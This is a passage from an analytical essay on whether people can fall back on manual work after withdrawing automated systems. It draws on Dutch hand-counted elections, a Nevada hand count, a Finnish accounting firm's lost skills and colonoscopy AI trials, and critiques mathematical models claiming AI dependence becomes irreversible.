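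In the summer of 2006, campaigners formed a group called "We don't trust voting computers" and obtained some Nedap voting machines. On 4 October, seven weeks before a general election, they demonstrated on national television that anyone who swapped a chip could make a machine miscount. They also showed that radio signals from a machine's display could reveal how someone was voting. The minister responsible had the chips replaced and the machines sealed.

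The intelligence service then found that a second type of machine, made by the company Sdu, was much easier to eavesdrop on. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines, which affected about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam. Some districts used paper, but others borrowed spare Nedap machines, so even at this early stage the fallback was partly another automated system.

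Going back to paper everywhere took longer and was nobody's first choice. In September 2007 an official commission recommended paper ballots that would be printed by one machine and counted by another. A prototype printer, with a metal shield to block the radio signals, weighed almost 100 kg, and officials would have had to test thousands of such printers individually. Scanners could not take hand-marked ballots because Dutch ballot papers are huge. In May 2008 the government settled on paper but still hoped to let poll workers enter the votes into a machine for counting. Parliament rejected this as well.

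The Dutch therefore settled on hand counting by elimination. This is good evidence that a fallback is an enabling condition, because they could reject one machine after another and still hold an election. Canada could not reject Phoenix in the same way, because it had to pay people whether or not it had a better system.

The count also worked, although some skill had faded. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) visited only a few polling stations at the next parliamentary election. Their report, *The Netherlands Early Parliamentary Elections 9 June 2010* (OSCE/ODIHR, 2010), concluded that the return to paper had caused "few significant problems". It attributed small difficulties with the count to the large ballot paper, unfamiliarity with hand counting and uneven training between municipalities. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports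 democracy, still listed electronic voting as abandoned when it reviewed its Dutch data in December 2023.

The Dutch probably managed this after more than a decade of machine voting because counting ballots is simple and easy to divide up. Each polling station can count its own ballots, and a voter in a parliamentary election chooses only one candidate. Municipalities also already had staff they could teach to count, because the machines had not replaced the people who checked voters' names.

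Ireland is a weaker test because most of the country never stopped using paper ballots. It tried voting machines in only three of 42 constituencies at the 2002 general election. It bought enough machines for the whole country, but suspended the plan in 2004 and later scrapped them. Officials elsewhere had kept counting pencil-marked ballots, so the fallback was still fully usable.

### Nye County's attempt to count by hand

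Nye County, a rural part of Nevada with about 33,000 registered voters, tried to bring back hand counting in 2022. Its commissioners acted on complaints from residents who had heard false claims that voting machines had been used to steal the 2020 presidential election. The long-serving county clerk resigned over the decision, and the commissioners appointed Mark Kampf, who supported hand counting, to replace the clerk.

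Counting began on 26 October with postal ballots. In each team, one person read out the names, another checked over the reader's shoulder and three others kept separate tallies. Stern's *Nevada officials begin unprecedented hand count of ballots*, for the Associated Press, reported that two teams each took about three hours to count 50 ballots. One team's tallies disagreed for eight candidates within the first half hour. A recount took nearly 40 minutes and left two of the eight mismatches unresolved. By the end of the day, about 60 volunteers had counted 900 ballots.

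At that speed, each ballot took 18 minutes of somebody's time:

5 people × 180 minutes ÷ 50 ballots = 18 minutes per ballot

If the county had paid its volunteers $15 an hour, each ballot would have cost $4.50. The Nevada Independent reported that the state ordered the count to stop until the county's procedure complied with the law. When counting resumed after election day, Kampf had eight days left and aimed to count 2,700 to 3,000 ballots a day, or at least 21,600 in all. At October's pace, counting that many would have taken 24 days and missed the state's deadline.

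But the volunteers had become much faster. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, they had counted about 3,000 ballots by mid-afternoon on the first day, despite many recounts. Practice may have helped, and so did the number of people, since more than 200 eventually took part. The county had also submitted new plans to the state in the meantime, which may have improved the procedure.

Kampf said in the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nye clerk says hand count was ‘more accurate’ than voting machines* that the final hand count was 99.89% accurate when compared with the machines. Kampf blamed most of the difference on the machines, which sometimes missed faint marks that people could see. This was the clerk's own assessment of a project the clerk had championed. The volunteers' totals were easier to trust because the county could compare them with the machines' totals, a check it would lose without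 the machines.

Nye never withdrew its machines. They produced the official result and had counted 90% of the ballots by midnight on election night. The hand count ran alongside them, so its failure would have embarrassed the county but not left the election undecided. By the end, Nye had something like a working fallback, but it was slow and needed a great deal of unpaid labour.

Nye may have struggled as much because of its size as because its people were out of practice. Places that do count by hand are hard to compare with it. In 2022 they held only about 0.2% of registered voters in the United States, according to McGraw Hill's *Nevada Agrees on Rules for Hand-Counting Ballots* (2022). The most populous county in the mainland states to rely entirely on hand counting, Owyhee County in Idaho, had a fifth as many voters as Nye. Esmeralda County, the smallest in Nevada, spent more than seven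 hours counting 317 primary ballots by hand that June.

The Dutch and American counts also differed in workload and preparation. American voters often choose candidates for many offices at once, so a team has many more votes to tally on each ballot. The Dutch government had made a national decision and had two years to prepare for the 2010 parliamentary election, while Nye improvised during an argument with the state. These differences could explain most of the contrast, which leaves little firm evidence about how much practice matters.

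### Does early withdrawal explain the surviving fallback?

Among these cases, the time a system had been in use is a poor predictor of the state of its fallback. This is some evidence against the possibility that skills, records and staff survive only because people withdraw systems early. If that were the reason, past withdrawals would be a poor guide to what happens after decades of delegation.

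| System | Approximate time in use | State of the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A-level algorithm | 4 days after results | Complete, with every grade on file |
| Phoenix | 8 weeks, when the last departments joined | Mostly gone |
| MiDAS's automatic fraud findings | 22 months | Staff could take over |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Up to 3 years | In daily use |
| Robodebt | Nearly 4 years | Old method usable but slow |
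| Dutch voting machines | 12 years of wide use by 2006 | Staff unfamiliar with it, but it worked |

Canada lost its fallback fastest because it had cut so many pay advisors before the Phoenix pay system started. The Dutch used voting machines for far longer and still managed to count votes by hand. How long a system had been in use seems to have mattered less than whether the employer kept the people who knew the old method and how quickly new people could learn it.

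An automated system also becomes harder to withdraw the longer it runs, because wrong decisions accumulate, as they did under Robodebt. A good fallback may itself cause an early withdrawal, as it did with England's A-level results, so the order of events can be misleading.

None of these cases combines decades of heavy use with work that is hard to relearn. Counting votes is easy, and Australia's compliance officers had been away from their old method for only a few years. The fallback reply, however, is about difficult work that people have not done for a long time. The Dutch experience is reassuring about simple tasks, but an air traffic controller or a surgeon may not recover a lost skill as easily as a poll worker.

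### Withdrawals that nobody attempted

These few cases are also a biased sample. Researchers and reporters learn about withdrawals when somebody announces them or a court orders them. If an agency considers switching off a harmful system, finds that nobody else can do the work and decides to repair it instead, the episode will not appear in a list of cancelled systems like the one Redden and colleagues compiled. Canada's discussion of going back to its old payroll is unusually well documented because the failure was enormous and MPs questioned ministers about it in public.

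This makes withdrawal look easier than it is, because the systems that people could not switch off are missing. It also makes it hard to tell whether surviving fallbacks mattered. Most automation is so recent that some of the old staff and methods remain, so a fallback would be present in most withdrawals even if it had made no difference. Better evidence comes from tracing what people did when they tried to manage without a system, as in the Netherlands, or concluded that they could not, as in Canada.

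The evidence therefore supports only a narrow version of premise 1. When a function had to continue, people could permanently give up an automated system without serious harm only if they had another way to do the work, or could prepare one before the work was next due. Usually people did the work themselves, though spare machines were enough for some Dutch districts in 2006. Even this narrow version rests mainly on Phoenix, the Irish shutdown and the Dutch elections, and one well-documented exception could disprove it.

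## How skills and staff disappear while the system works

People who switch off an automated system that does essential work need another way to do that work, so the condition of this alternative matters long before anyone considers switching off. Premise 2 of the fallback reply is that delegation erodes the alternative. Individuals can forget a skill or never learn it. Organisations can lose the staff, training and records that a task needs, even if their remaining experts are as skilled as before.

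### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but could automate only what they knew how to automate. That left operators with an odd collection of other tasks, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over if it failed.

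Taking over from an automated system is harder than running the plant by hand every day, because something has usually gone wrong that calls for more skill than normal, and the operator has had less practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far the other way and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may run the plant like a beginner.

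Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace that. Watching a machine is not much better than classroom teaching. Even a highly motivated person cannot look out for rare faults for more than about half an hour, and operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants then relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

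Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency. This is a smaller problem when the automated system is withdrawn as planned, because staff have time to catch up. They may even have time to relearn a skill, provided they know they have lost it.

### The accounting firm that forgot a step

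Latent skill loss is a loss of human skill that goes unnoticed until an automated system stops working. It is hard to study, because organisations seldom switch off a reliable system and have little reason to let researchers watch what happens next. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a case the researchers came across by chance while interviewing accountants at a Finnish firm about automation in general.

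The firm had almost 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies. This included accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, whose cost is spread over several years as depreciation. Finnish companies can record one amount of depreciation in their accounts and another in their tax returns, and somebody has to keep track of the difference. For example, a hypothetical company that recorded €10,000 a year in its accounts but claimed only €6,000 for tax would have a difference of €20,000 to explain after five years. If nobody had kept track, the source of the difference would be hard to find.

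The firm bought software that did all this. Accountants entered what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the software calculated both sets of figures, filled in the tax forms and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The 2018 paper says the firm used it for over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), which gives a fuller account, says seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

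The software almost never made mistakes, and the accountants stopped checking it. They were legally responsible for the tax reports but submitted them without examining them. One accountant copied and pasted the software's suggested replies to the tax office. Another often stopped listening during training on new tax rules, because the software would apply the rules anyway. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely asked it to. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations made it easier to rely on the software, since the accountants knew they could look things up if they had to.

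In 2015 managers decided to simplify the firm's IT by moving everything to one general accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some features to be carried over, but they could not list everything the old software had done. The firm left out one feature as a "luxury", but it turned out to be the one that allocated the depreciation differences. Nobody allocated them by hand, because nobody realised it had to be done.

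Eventually the balance sheets stopped matching, and clients and the tax office began to ask why. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the allocations had not been done for two years, but one accountant remembered noticing the problem after one year.

Of two accountants who had used both systems, one had handled fixed assets before the software arrived and had lost much of the skill. The other had started with the software and never fully learned the manual method. The firm had made a third employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but that person disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards. The head of the unit knew the subject well but had no idea that the staff did not. When asked where a number in a tax report came from, an accountant said it came from the software's report.

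### How the accountants recovered

The accountants could still open old client accounts in the discontinued software, so they compared its past results with their new calculations. They also copied its tax forms into spreadsheets and worked backwards to find out how it had reached the figures. This was enough for the simpler cases. The accountants also read the software's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote their own instructions as they went. Managers ran workshops, sent staff on courses at the chamber of commerce and made attendance compulsory. For the hardest problems, including the missing allocations, the firm paid the software's vendor for advice.

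By mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to drop the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. That is slow for a task that every professional accountant should be able to handle, according to an official of the national accounting association. But the firm recovered, and used outside help to keep its clients' accounts going in the meantime.

The recovery depended on knowledge that survived elsewhere. The vendor was still in business, the old accounts were readable, and the tax rules were public. If every accounting firm in Finland had relied on the same software and the vendor had closed, the accountants would have found far fewer people to ask. The software also followed fixed rules, which people could work out from its results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues consider skill loss more troubling when the system is an AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

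### Why reliable software makes the loss worse

The 2023 study explains the episode as a feedback loop:

1. Fixed-asset accounting is tedious, so accountants leave more of it to the software.
2. The software seldom fails, so they stop checking its results and studying the rules.
3. They forget the manual method, and newcomers do not learn it.
4. The task is now harder to do by hand than before, so they rely on the software even more.

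Similarly, managers saw no reason to test anyone's skills or insist on training, because the software let the same staff do more work with fewer errors. Only one accountant had to attend outside courses. The withdrawal in 2015 reversed this process, as practice made the manual work easier and so reduced the need for the software.

An unreliable system erodes staff skills less, because its failures keep people in practice. Bainbridge made the same point about plants with frequent alarms, whose operators get plenty of experience. Past withdrawals may therefore be a poor guide to how well staff would cope with future ones, since a system that makes obvious mistakes is both more likely to be switched off and more likely to have users who can still work without it. Staff would probably be least prepared to take over from a system that had worked well for years and then turned out to be harmful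 in a way they had not noticed.

The feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 2018 paper rests on one firm and three key interviews. The 2023 study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four of them had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody had tested their skills before the software arrived. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say when the skills disappeared. Managers also dropped a function without finding out what it did. That could have caused errors even in a firm with well-practised staff, though they would probably have noticed sooner. A firm whose accountants had stayed in practice might also have dropped the same software without trouble and never come to researchers' attention.

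### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some measurements of skill loss come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. The doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. In the examinations without AI, the detection rate was 22.4%, down about a fifth from 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

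The study has an obvious weakness because it compares two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study covered only one AI system and that the endoscopy department had undergone other major changes.

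The results with AI switched on also suggest that another factor was involved. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) reports a detection rate of 25.3% in those examinations, lower than the rate before the centres had AI. Yet Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Perhaps the Polish doctors had lost so much skill that AI only partly made up for the loss. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have used AI for different patients. The study cannot show which explanation is correct.

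The fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors can be affected, but chance would produce a similar pattern, because a centre with an unusually good few months is likely to do worse in the next few whether or not it buys new equipment. In a review of the evidence on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez treats the Polish result as a possible effect that still needs testing.

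### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the withdrawal of AI. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which differs slightly from the measure used in the Polish study.

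| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed. The less experienced doctors still look better than at the start, but almost all of that improvement disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations, because those who found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last stage. AI seems to have helped the less experienced doctors while it was on without teaching them much. Six of the 13 doctors had lower detection rates at the end than at the beginning, five had higher rates, and two had about the same.

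Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. For example, if AI changes where a doctor looks, the old habit may return once the doctor stops using it. That would help an organisation deciding whether it can withdraw a system, since a temporary drop in skill is much easier to manage than a permanent one.

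But the Norwegian trial could easily have missed a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible results includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it, and some doctors found its alerts annoying. The doctors may have kept their skill because they never relied on the system.

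The doctors' exposure to AI was also short. Each did between 69 and 312 examinations with it, whereas the Finnish accountants had used their software for years. In both countries, doctors still held the camera and made the decisions. AI took over only part of one task, so these studies provide little evidence about what happens when a system does nearly all the work.

### Chatbots and coding agents

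Evidence on AI systems that write text and code is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which experienced software developers assumed that an AI agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also argue that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills they need to supervise it. But many of the studies observe people while they use AI, and a developer who checks an agent's code carelessly may still be able to write good code alone.

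People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced developers worked on large software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement still matters because people who cannot tell whether AI is helping them may also be unable to tell how well they would do without it.

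Even a warning may not stop people from trusting a system too much. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained to use AI still followed a model's wrong advice. The trial shows excessive trust rather than lost skill, but in the Finnish firm the loss of skill followed excessive trust.

### When an organisation loses capacity but nobody forgets

An organisation can become unable to do a task by hand even if none of its staff get any worse at it. The throughput ratio introduced earlier shows how:

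throughput ratio = (trained staff × cases each can handle per hour) ÷ cases the system handles per hour

Fading skill reduces only the number of cases each person can handle manually. Job cuts reduce the number of people, and growing use of the system increases the number of cases. In an invented example, an office automates its benefit claims and reviews its manual fallback ten years later.

| | At the start | Ten years later |
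|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 50 | 20 |
| Cases each can handle per hour | 4 | 2 |
| Cases the system handles per hour | 200 | 800 |
| Throughput ratio | 100% | 5% |

If the office retrained its 20 remaining staff to work at their old speed, the ratio would rise only to 10%. If it also replaced the 30 who had left, the ratio would reach 25%. The rest of the gap comes entirely from growth in the number of cases, so more practice would not close it.

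In the Phoenix, Swanwick and Robodebt cases, too few staff and too much work were a bigger obstacle to working by hand than fading skill. When the volume of work grows beyond what staff can handle by hand, the shortfall does not always matter, because the extra work may not be worth doing, as with many of Robodebt's cases. But an office that automates benefit claims cannot ignore three-quarters of its claimants.

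Breast screening shows how staff time can disappear for good reasons. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each set of images. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women there, in which AI support cut the reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The trial cut no jobs. But if a screening programme reduced its radiologists' reading time by 44%, it would need almost 80% more reading time to go back to the old method. It would also detect fewer cancers after going back, even if its radiologists were as skilled as before. Keeping idle radiologists in case the programme withdraws AI would be hard to justify when they could be treating other patients.

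### The loss of junior posts

A fallback also needs new people to replace those who retire. In many professions, beginners learn by doing simple tasks while someone more experienced checks their work. Rohde argues that AI can break this arrangement without any obvious drop in output. Managers see AI produce what looks like a professional's work, conclude that they need fewer professionals, and hire fewer beginners. When experienced staff then leave, the knowledge they never wrote down is lost.

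Such a loss would be slow to show. Suppose a profession has 30-year careers, with equal numbers of people at every stage, and stops hiring. In the first year, it loses only one person in 30. After ten years, a third of its people have gone, but those who remain have an average of 20 years' experience, up from 15. An employer who looked only at the quality of the current staff would see an improvement. Meanwhile, nobody is learning to replace them, and the number of people who could teach a new generation is falling.

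There is more evidence that employers are hiring less than that reduced hiring has already damaged anyone's ability to fall back on manual work. Salesforce, an American software company, has said that AI reduced some of its need to hire engineers and customer service staff. Rohde accepts that such statements do not show AI replacing workers one for one, and the paper reviews existing findings and adds no new data. Companies may also have reasons to credit AI for job cuts they would have made anyway.

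Sometimes the staff shortage begins before automation. Years before Canada introduced its Phoenix payroll system, its pay experts were already nearing retirement. It would be wrong to blame automation for the whole loss in such cases, since the old method might have become unworkable even without it. Automation can still make the shortage permanent, because an employer that thinks it no longer needs the experts will not train successors.

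### Records and rules that only the software holds

The Finnish accountants had enough records to reconstruct a method they had partly forgotten, but an organisation may lose its records too. While a system works, keeping only electronic records is cheaper than also maintaining a paper copy, and staff have little reason to write down rules that the software applies for them. The knowledge may then exist only outside the organisation. At the accounting firm, the vendor followed changes in tax law and built them into updates, so the firm could comply with rules its own staff had never studied.

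Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that this gives the vendor more bargaining power. It also makes the vendor part of the fallback. The firm bought back some of its missing expertise from the company whose product it had dropped, which it could do because the vendor was willing to sell. A customer that withdraws a system because it no longer trusts the vendor would find it harder to rely on the vendor for this help.

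### Skills that people keep or gain

Delegation does not always make people less skilled. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. One study found no loss of skill among employees who used software to run a company's main business processes. Another found that employees knew less about the task but more about the software, which could keep their performance up. Staff in computerised government offices needed more technical skill than before and, surprisingly, more social skill.

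These gains are real, but most do not help staff when they have to work manually. Knowing how to get good results from a program is of little use once the program is off. An employer could therefore see its staff perform better every year while their ability to work without the system declined. Research that measures performance only with the system running cannot detect this decline, which may explain some of the disagreement.

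Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. The doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, though this may have come from three years of ordinary experience. Workers may also stay in practice by choice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

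Premise 2 is therefore right about a common tendency but too strong as a general rule. People who rely almost completely on a system for a long time can lose the ability to do the task themselves, as happened in Finland, while doctors who use AI for part of a task may lose little or no skill permanently. The case for erosion is stronger for whole organisations, because cutting staff and taking on more work reduce the fallback even if individuals keep their skills. But employers choose how many people to keep and train, so using the software does not automatically cause this kind of erosion.

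Staff can also end up more skilled after losing an automated system. The Finnish accountant who had never fully learned the manual method had to learn it after 2015, and the firm gained written instructions it had not had before. Their manager was frustrated at losing the software but pleased that the staff understood their work better. The manager still expected the firm to automate more, because profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin to pay for so much manual work.

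## When does a reversal become impossible? A model and its limits

Canadian ministers said in 2016 that there was "no going back" from the Phoenix payroll system, although the government could have rebuilt the old one with enough money and time. Warnings about AI often use similar language, and it is easy to confuse being unwilling to go back with being unable to. The difference matters for the fallback reply, because a loss of skill is much less worrying if people can repair it.

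### Four meanings of "impossible"

A reversal is physically impossible if something it needs no longer exists and no amount of time or money would bring it about. For example, if nobody kept a casual worker's payslips from 2004, officials cannot work out what that person earned in a particular fortnight.

More often, people call a reversal impossible because it would be too slow to matter. England could have held new exams after it dropped the A-level algorithm, but not before the university year began. A reversal may also cost more than anyone will pay, as when Australia decided against recalculating 5.5 million old debts by hand. Or it can be politically blocked, meaning that people with power refuse it even though it is affordable and quick. Ministers defended Robodebt for almost three years after the press had exposed its errors, even though stopping it took only an instruction.

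These obstacles need different remedies. Money can cover a high cost but cannot recreate a lost payslip, and a new minister may remove a political block within a day.

The reversal cost is everything people lose or spend when they move a task from an automated system to another method, including harm done during the change. It usually rises over time, and the question is whether it ever becomes infinite.

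### Why technologies get harder to change

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, gave the best-known account of how technologies become harder to reverse in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

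A technology becomes harder to control partly because other things adapt to it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Anyone who wants to change the technology then has to change those things too. For instance, Canada's replacement for the Phoenix pay system will also replace more than 30 personnel systems.

Demand can adapt as well. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth seems to prove the planners right. Something similar could happen to an office that automates claims processing, if faster decisions attract more claims.

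Collingridge identified other obstacles. Competition narrows the options that firms and countries consider, and experts committed to a technology can shield it from criticism. Large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure are especially expensive to correct. Collingridge therefore favoured choosing small, flexible systems and keeping several options open.

These obstacles make a reversal slower, more expensive or politically harder, but none makes it physically impossible. Collingridge's account also has no point at which "costly" turns into "impossible". Finding one requires a stronger claim about how people lose and regain skills.

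### A model of skill and delegation

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue that once AI is good enough, people can become so dependent on it that recovery is practically impossible. The three are electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea.

Their model, published in March 2026, follows two quantities. Human skill, *H*, runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete mastery. Delegation, *D*, is the share of the work that people hand to AI. Skill changes at this rate:

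d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

Everything before the minus sign describes learning:

- *a* is the learning rate.
- (*H* + *e*) makes learning faster for people who already know something, as when algebra helps a student learn calculus. Park and colleagues set *e* at 0.01, to allow a little learning from nothing through education or training.
- (1 − *H*) slows progress as people approach mastery.
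- (1 − *D*) means that people learn only from the work they still do themselves.

The last term, *bHD*, represents forgetting. It grows with the forgetting rate *b*, how much skill people have and how much they delegate.

Delegation follows a second equation, in which *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*:

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*g*(*K* − *H*) + *cD*]

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and *g* sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The term *cD* represents social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do.

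The equations have two stable states, meaning that the population returns to them after a small disturbance. The first, in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, is stable as long as *K* is below 1. The second, in which people have no skill and delegate everything, is stable at every value of *K*. Even at *K* = 0, where the AI is useless, social pressure alone would keep people delegating. A tipping point separates the two states, and a population that starts on the second state's side of it slides into dependence.

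### The threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps at different values of *K* to see how good the AI has to be before people's skills decline.

| AI capability, *K* | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill falls most steeply near *K* = 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. They estimate *K* for real AI models by dividing each model's scores on four tests, including the American medical licensing and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. Their estimate was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and it reached 0.96 for models released by April 2025.

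But the threshold depends heavily on people's initial skill. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8, so at *K* = 0.85 the AI was better than most of them. In Park and colleagues' supplementary analysis, a population that starts at 0.95 and delegates only 2% of its work keeps almost all its skill at every *K* below 1. The threshold of 0.85 is therefore partly a result of starting at 0.8, and a population of experts would keep its skill up to a higher *K*.

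Park and colleagues found that the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed other settings, such as the learning rate and social pressure. Their tables of these checks do not include changes to the starting skill. Exam scores are also a doubtful measure of *K*, because passing the bar exam is only part of being able to do a lawyer's job. Park and colleagues accept that their values are upper bounds and call the threshold a hypothesis that still needs testing.

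### How long recovery takes with the AI off

The irreversibility claim is easier to test, because it follows from the first equation alone. Park and colleagues write that recovery from near-zero skill takes roughly 1/(*ae*), which is 100/*a* when *e* is 0.01. They conclude that after delegating for a decade, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

Suppose a government switches the AI off and people do all the work. *D* is then 0, the forgetting term disappears, and the time to climb from no skill to a given level *H* is:

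time = ln[(*H* + *e*) ÷ (*e*(1 − *H*))] ÷ [*a*(1 + *e*)]

With *e* at 0.01, people reach half of full skill after about 4.6/*a* and nine-tenths after about 6.7/*a*. Both times are far shorter than 100/*a*, which would be the estimate if skill kept growing at its slow initial rate. In this model, existing skill speeds up further learning, so by the time skill has reached 0.01, it is already growing about twice as fast as it did at zero.

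The paper gives two incompatible answers. With *a* at 0.05, as in the simulations, the formula gives 92 time units to reach half of full skill. The supplement gives about 2,000, which is 1/(*ae*). The main text elsewhere gives 77.8, close to the formula's result when skill starts at 0.01 instead of zero. The warning about centuries is consistent only with the figure of 2,000.

The claim still fails if *e* is smaller. Cutting *e* a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only doubles the time to reach half, to 9.2/*a*. Recovery fails to begin only if *H* and *e* are both exactly zero, meaning that nobody has any skill or any way to acquire it. Reversal would then be physically impossible, but the model excludes this case by including a positive *e*.

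At the rates in the simulations, where *b* is 0.03, a decade of delegation also does not lead to centuries of recovery. Park and colleagues do not say how long one time unit is. If it is a month, ten years of complete delegation would cut full skill to about 0.03, and people would need nine years to get back to 0.9. If it is a year, skill would fall only to 0.74, and getting back to 0.9 would take about 23 years.

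### What keeps people dependent

In this model, continued delegation does more than lost skill to keep people dependent. If the AI comes back before *H* has passed *K*, people start delegating again. At *K* = 0.9 and the simulation's settings, delegation from a low level initially grows about nine times as fast as skill does from near zero. A shutdown would therefore achieve little unless it lasted long enough for *H* to pass *K*.

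People can rebuild their skill without switching the AI off completely. At the simulation's rates, people starting with no skill would eventually reach a level of about 0.41 if a rule held delegation at one half, and about 0.85 if it held delegation at one fifth.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) supports this reading with a similar model that uses different equations. The model also has a state of high skill and one of deep dependence, but the two appear together only when people adjust how much they delegate based on how well the AI performs. If delegation is fixed, there is a single stable level of skill. With no AI, everyone who starts above zero skill eventually returns to full skill.

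Individual choice may still not be enough to reverse AI adoption. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members copy colleagues who seem to be doing better. Someone who gives up AI after long use starts with little skill and does worse than everyone else for a while. If that person goes back to AI before catching up, nobody copies their decision to give it up.

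In Lambiotte's model, how quickly people relearn affects whether a fully dependent population can return to working alone, but how quickly they forget does not. In one version, people drift back only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 32% of an expert's. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 49%, which makes a return easier.

Even a temporary advantage can trap people. Lambiotte doubled the benefit of AI for a while, as might happen during a period of low prices, and then returned it to its original level. Every simulated population went back to mostly working without AI after 15 time units of the higher benefit, but none did after 17. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, 17 time units would be roughly four months, but Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so this figure is only an illustration.

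These traps would not necessarily stop a withdrawal. In the models, people decide for themselves how much to delegate, and no government or manager can switch the system off for everyone, which is what a withdrawal does. Somebody would have to impose the withdrawal and keep it in place while people still performed worse than the AI. That could be politically very difficult, but it is a different problem from being unable to relearn.

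### From time units to years

All the recovery times depend on *a*, and Park and colleagues use very different values for it. They use 0.05 in their simulations, estimate 0.013 (presumably per year) from school test scores, and use 1.0 as a conventional value when they estimate forgetting rates in particular fields.

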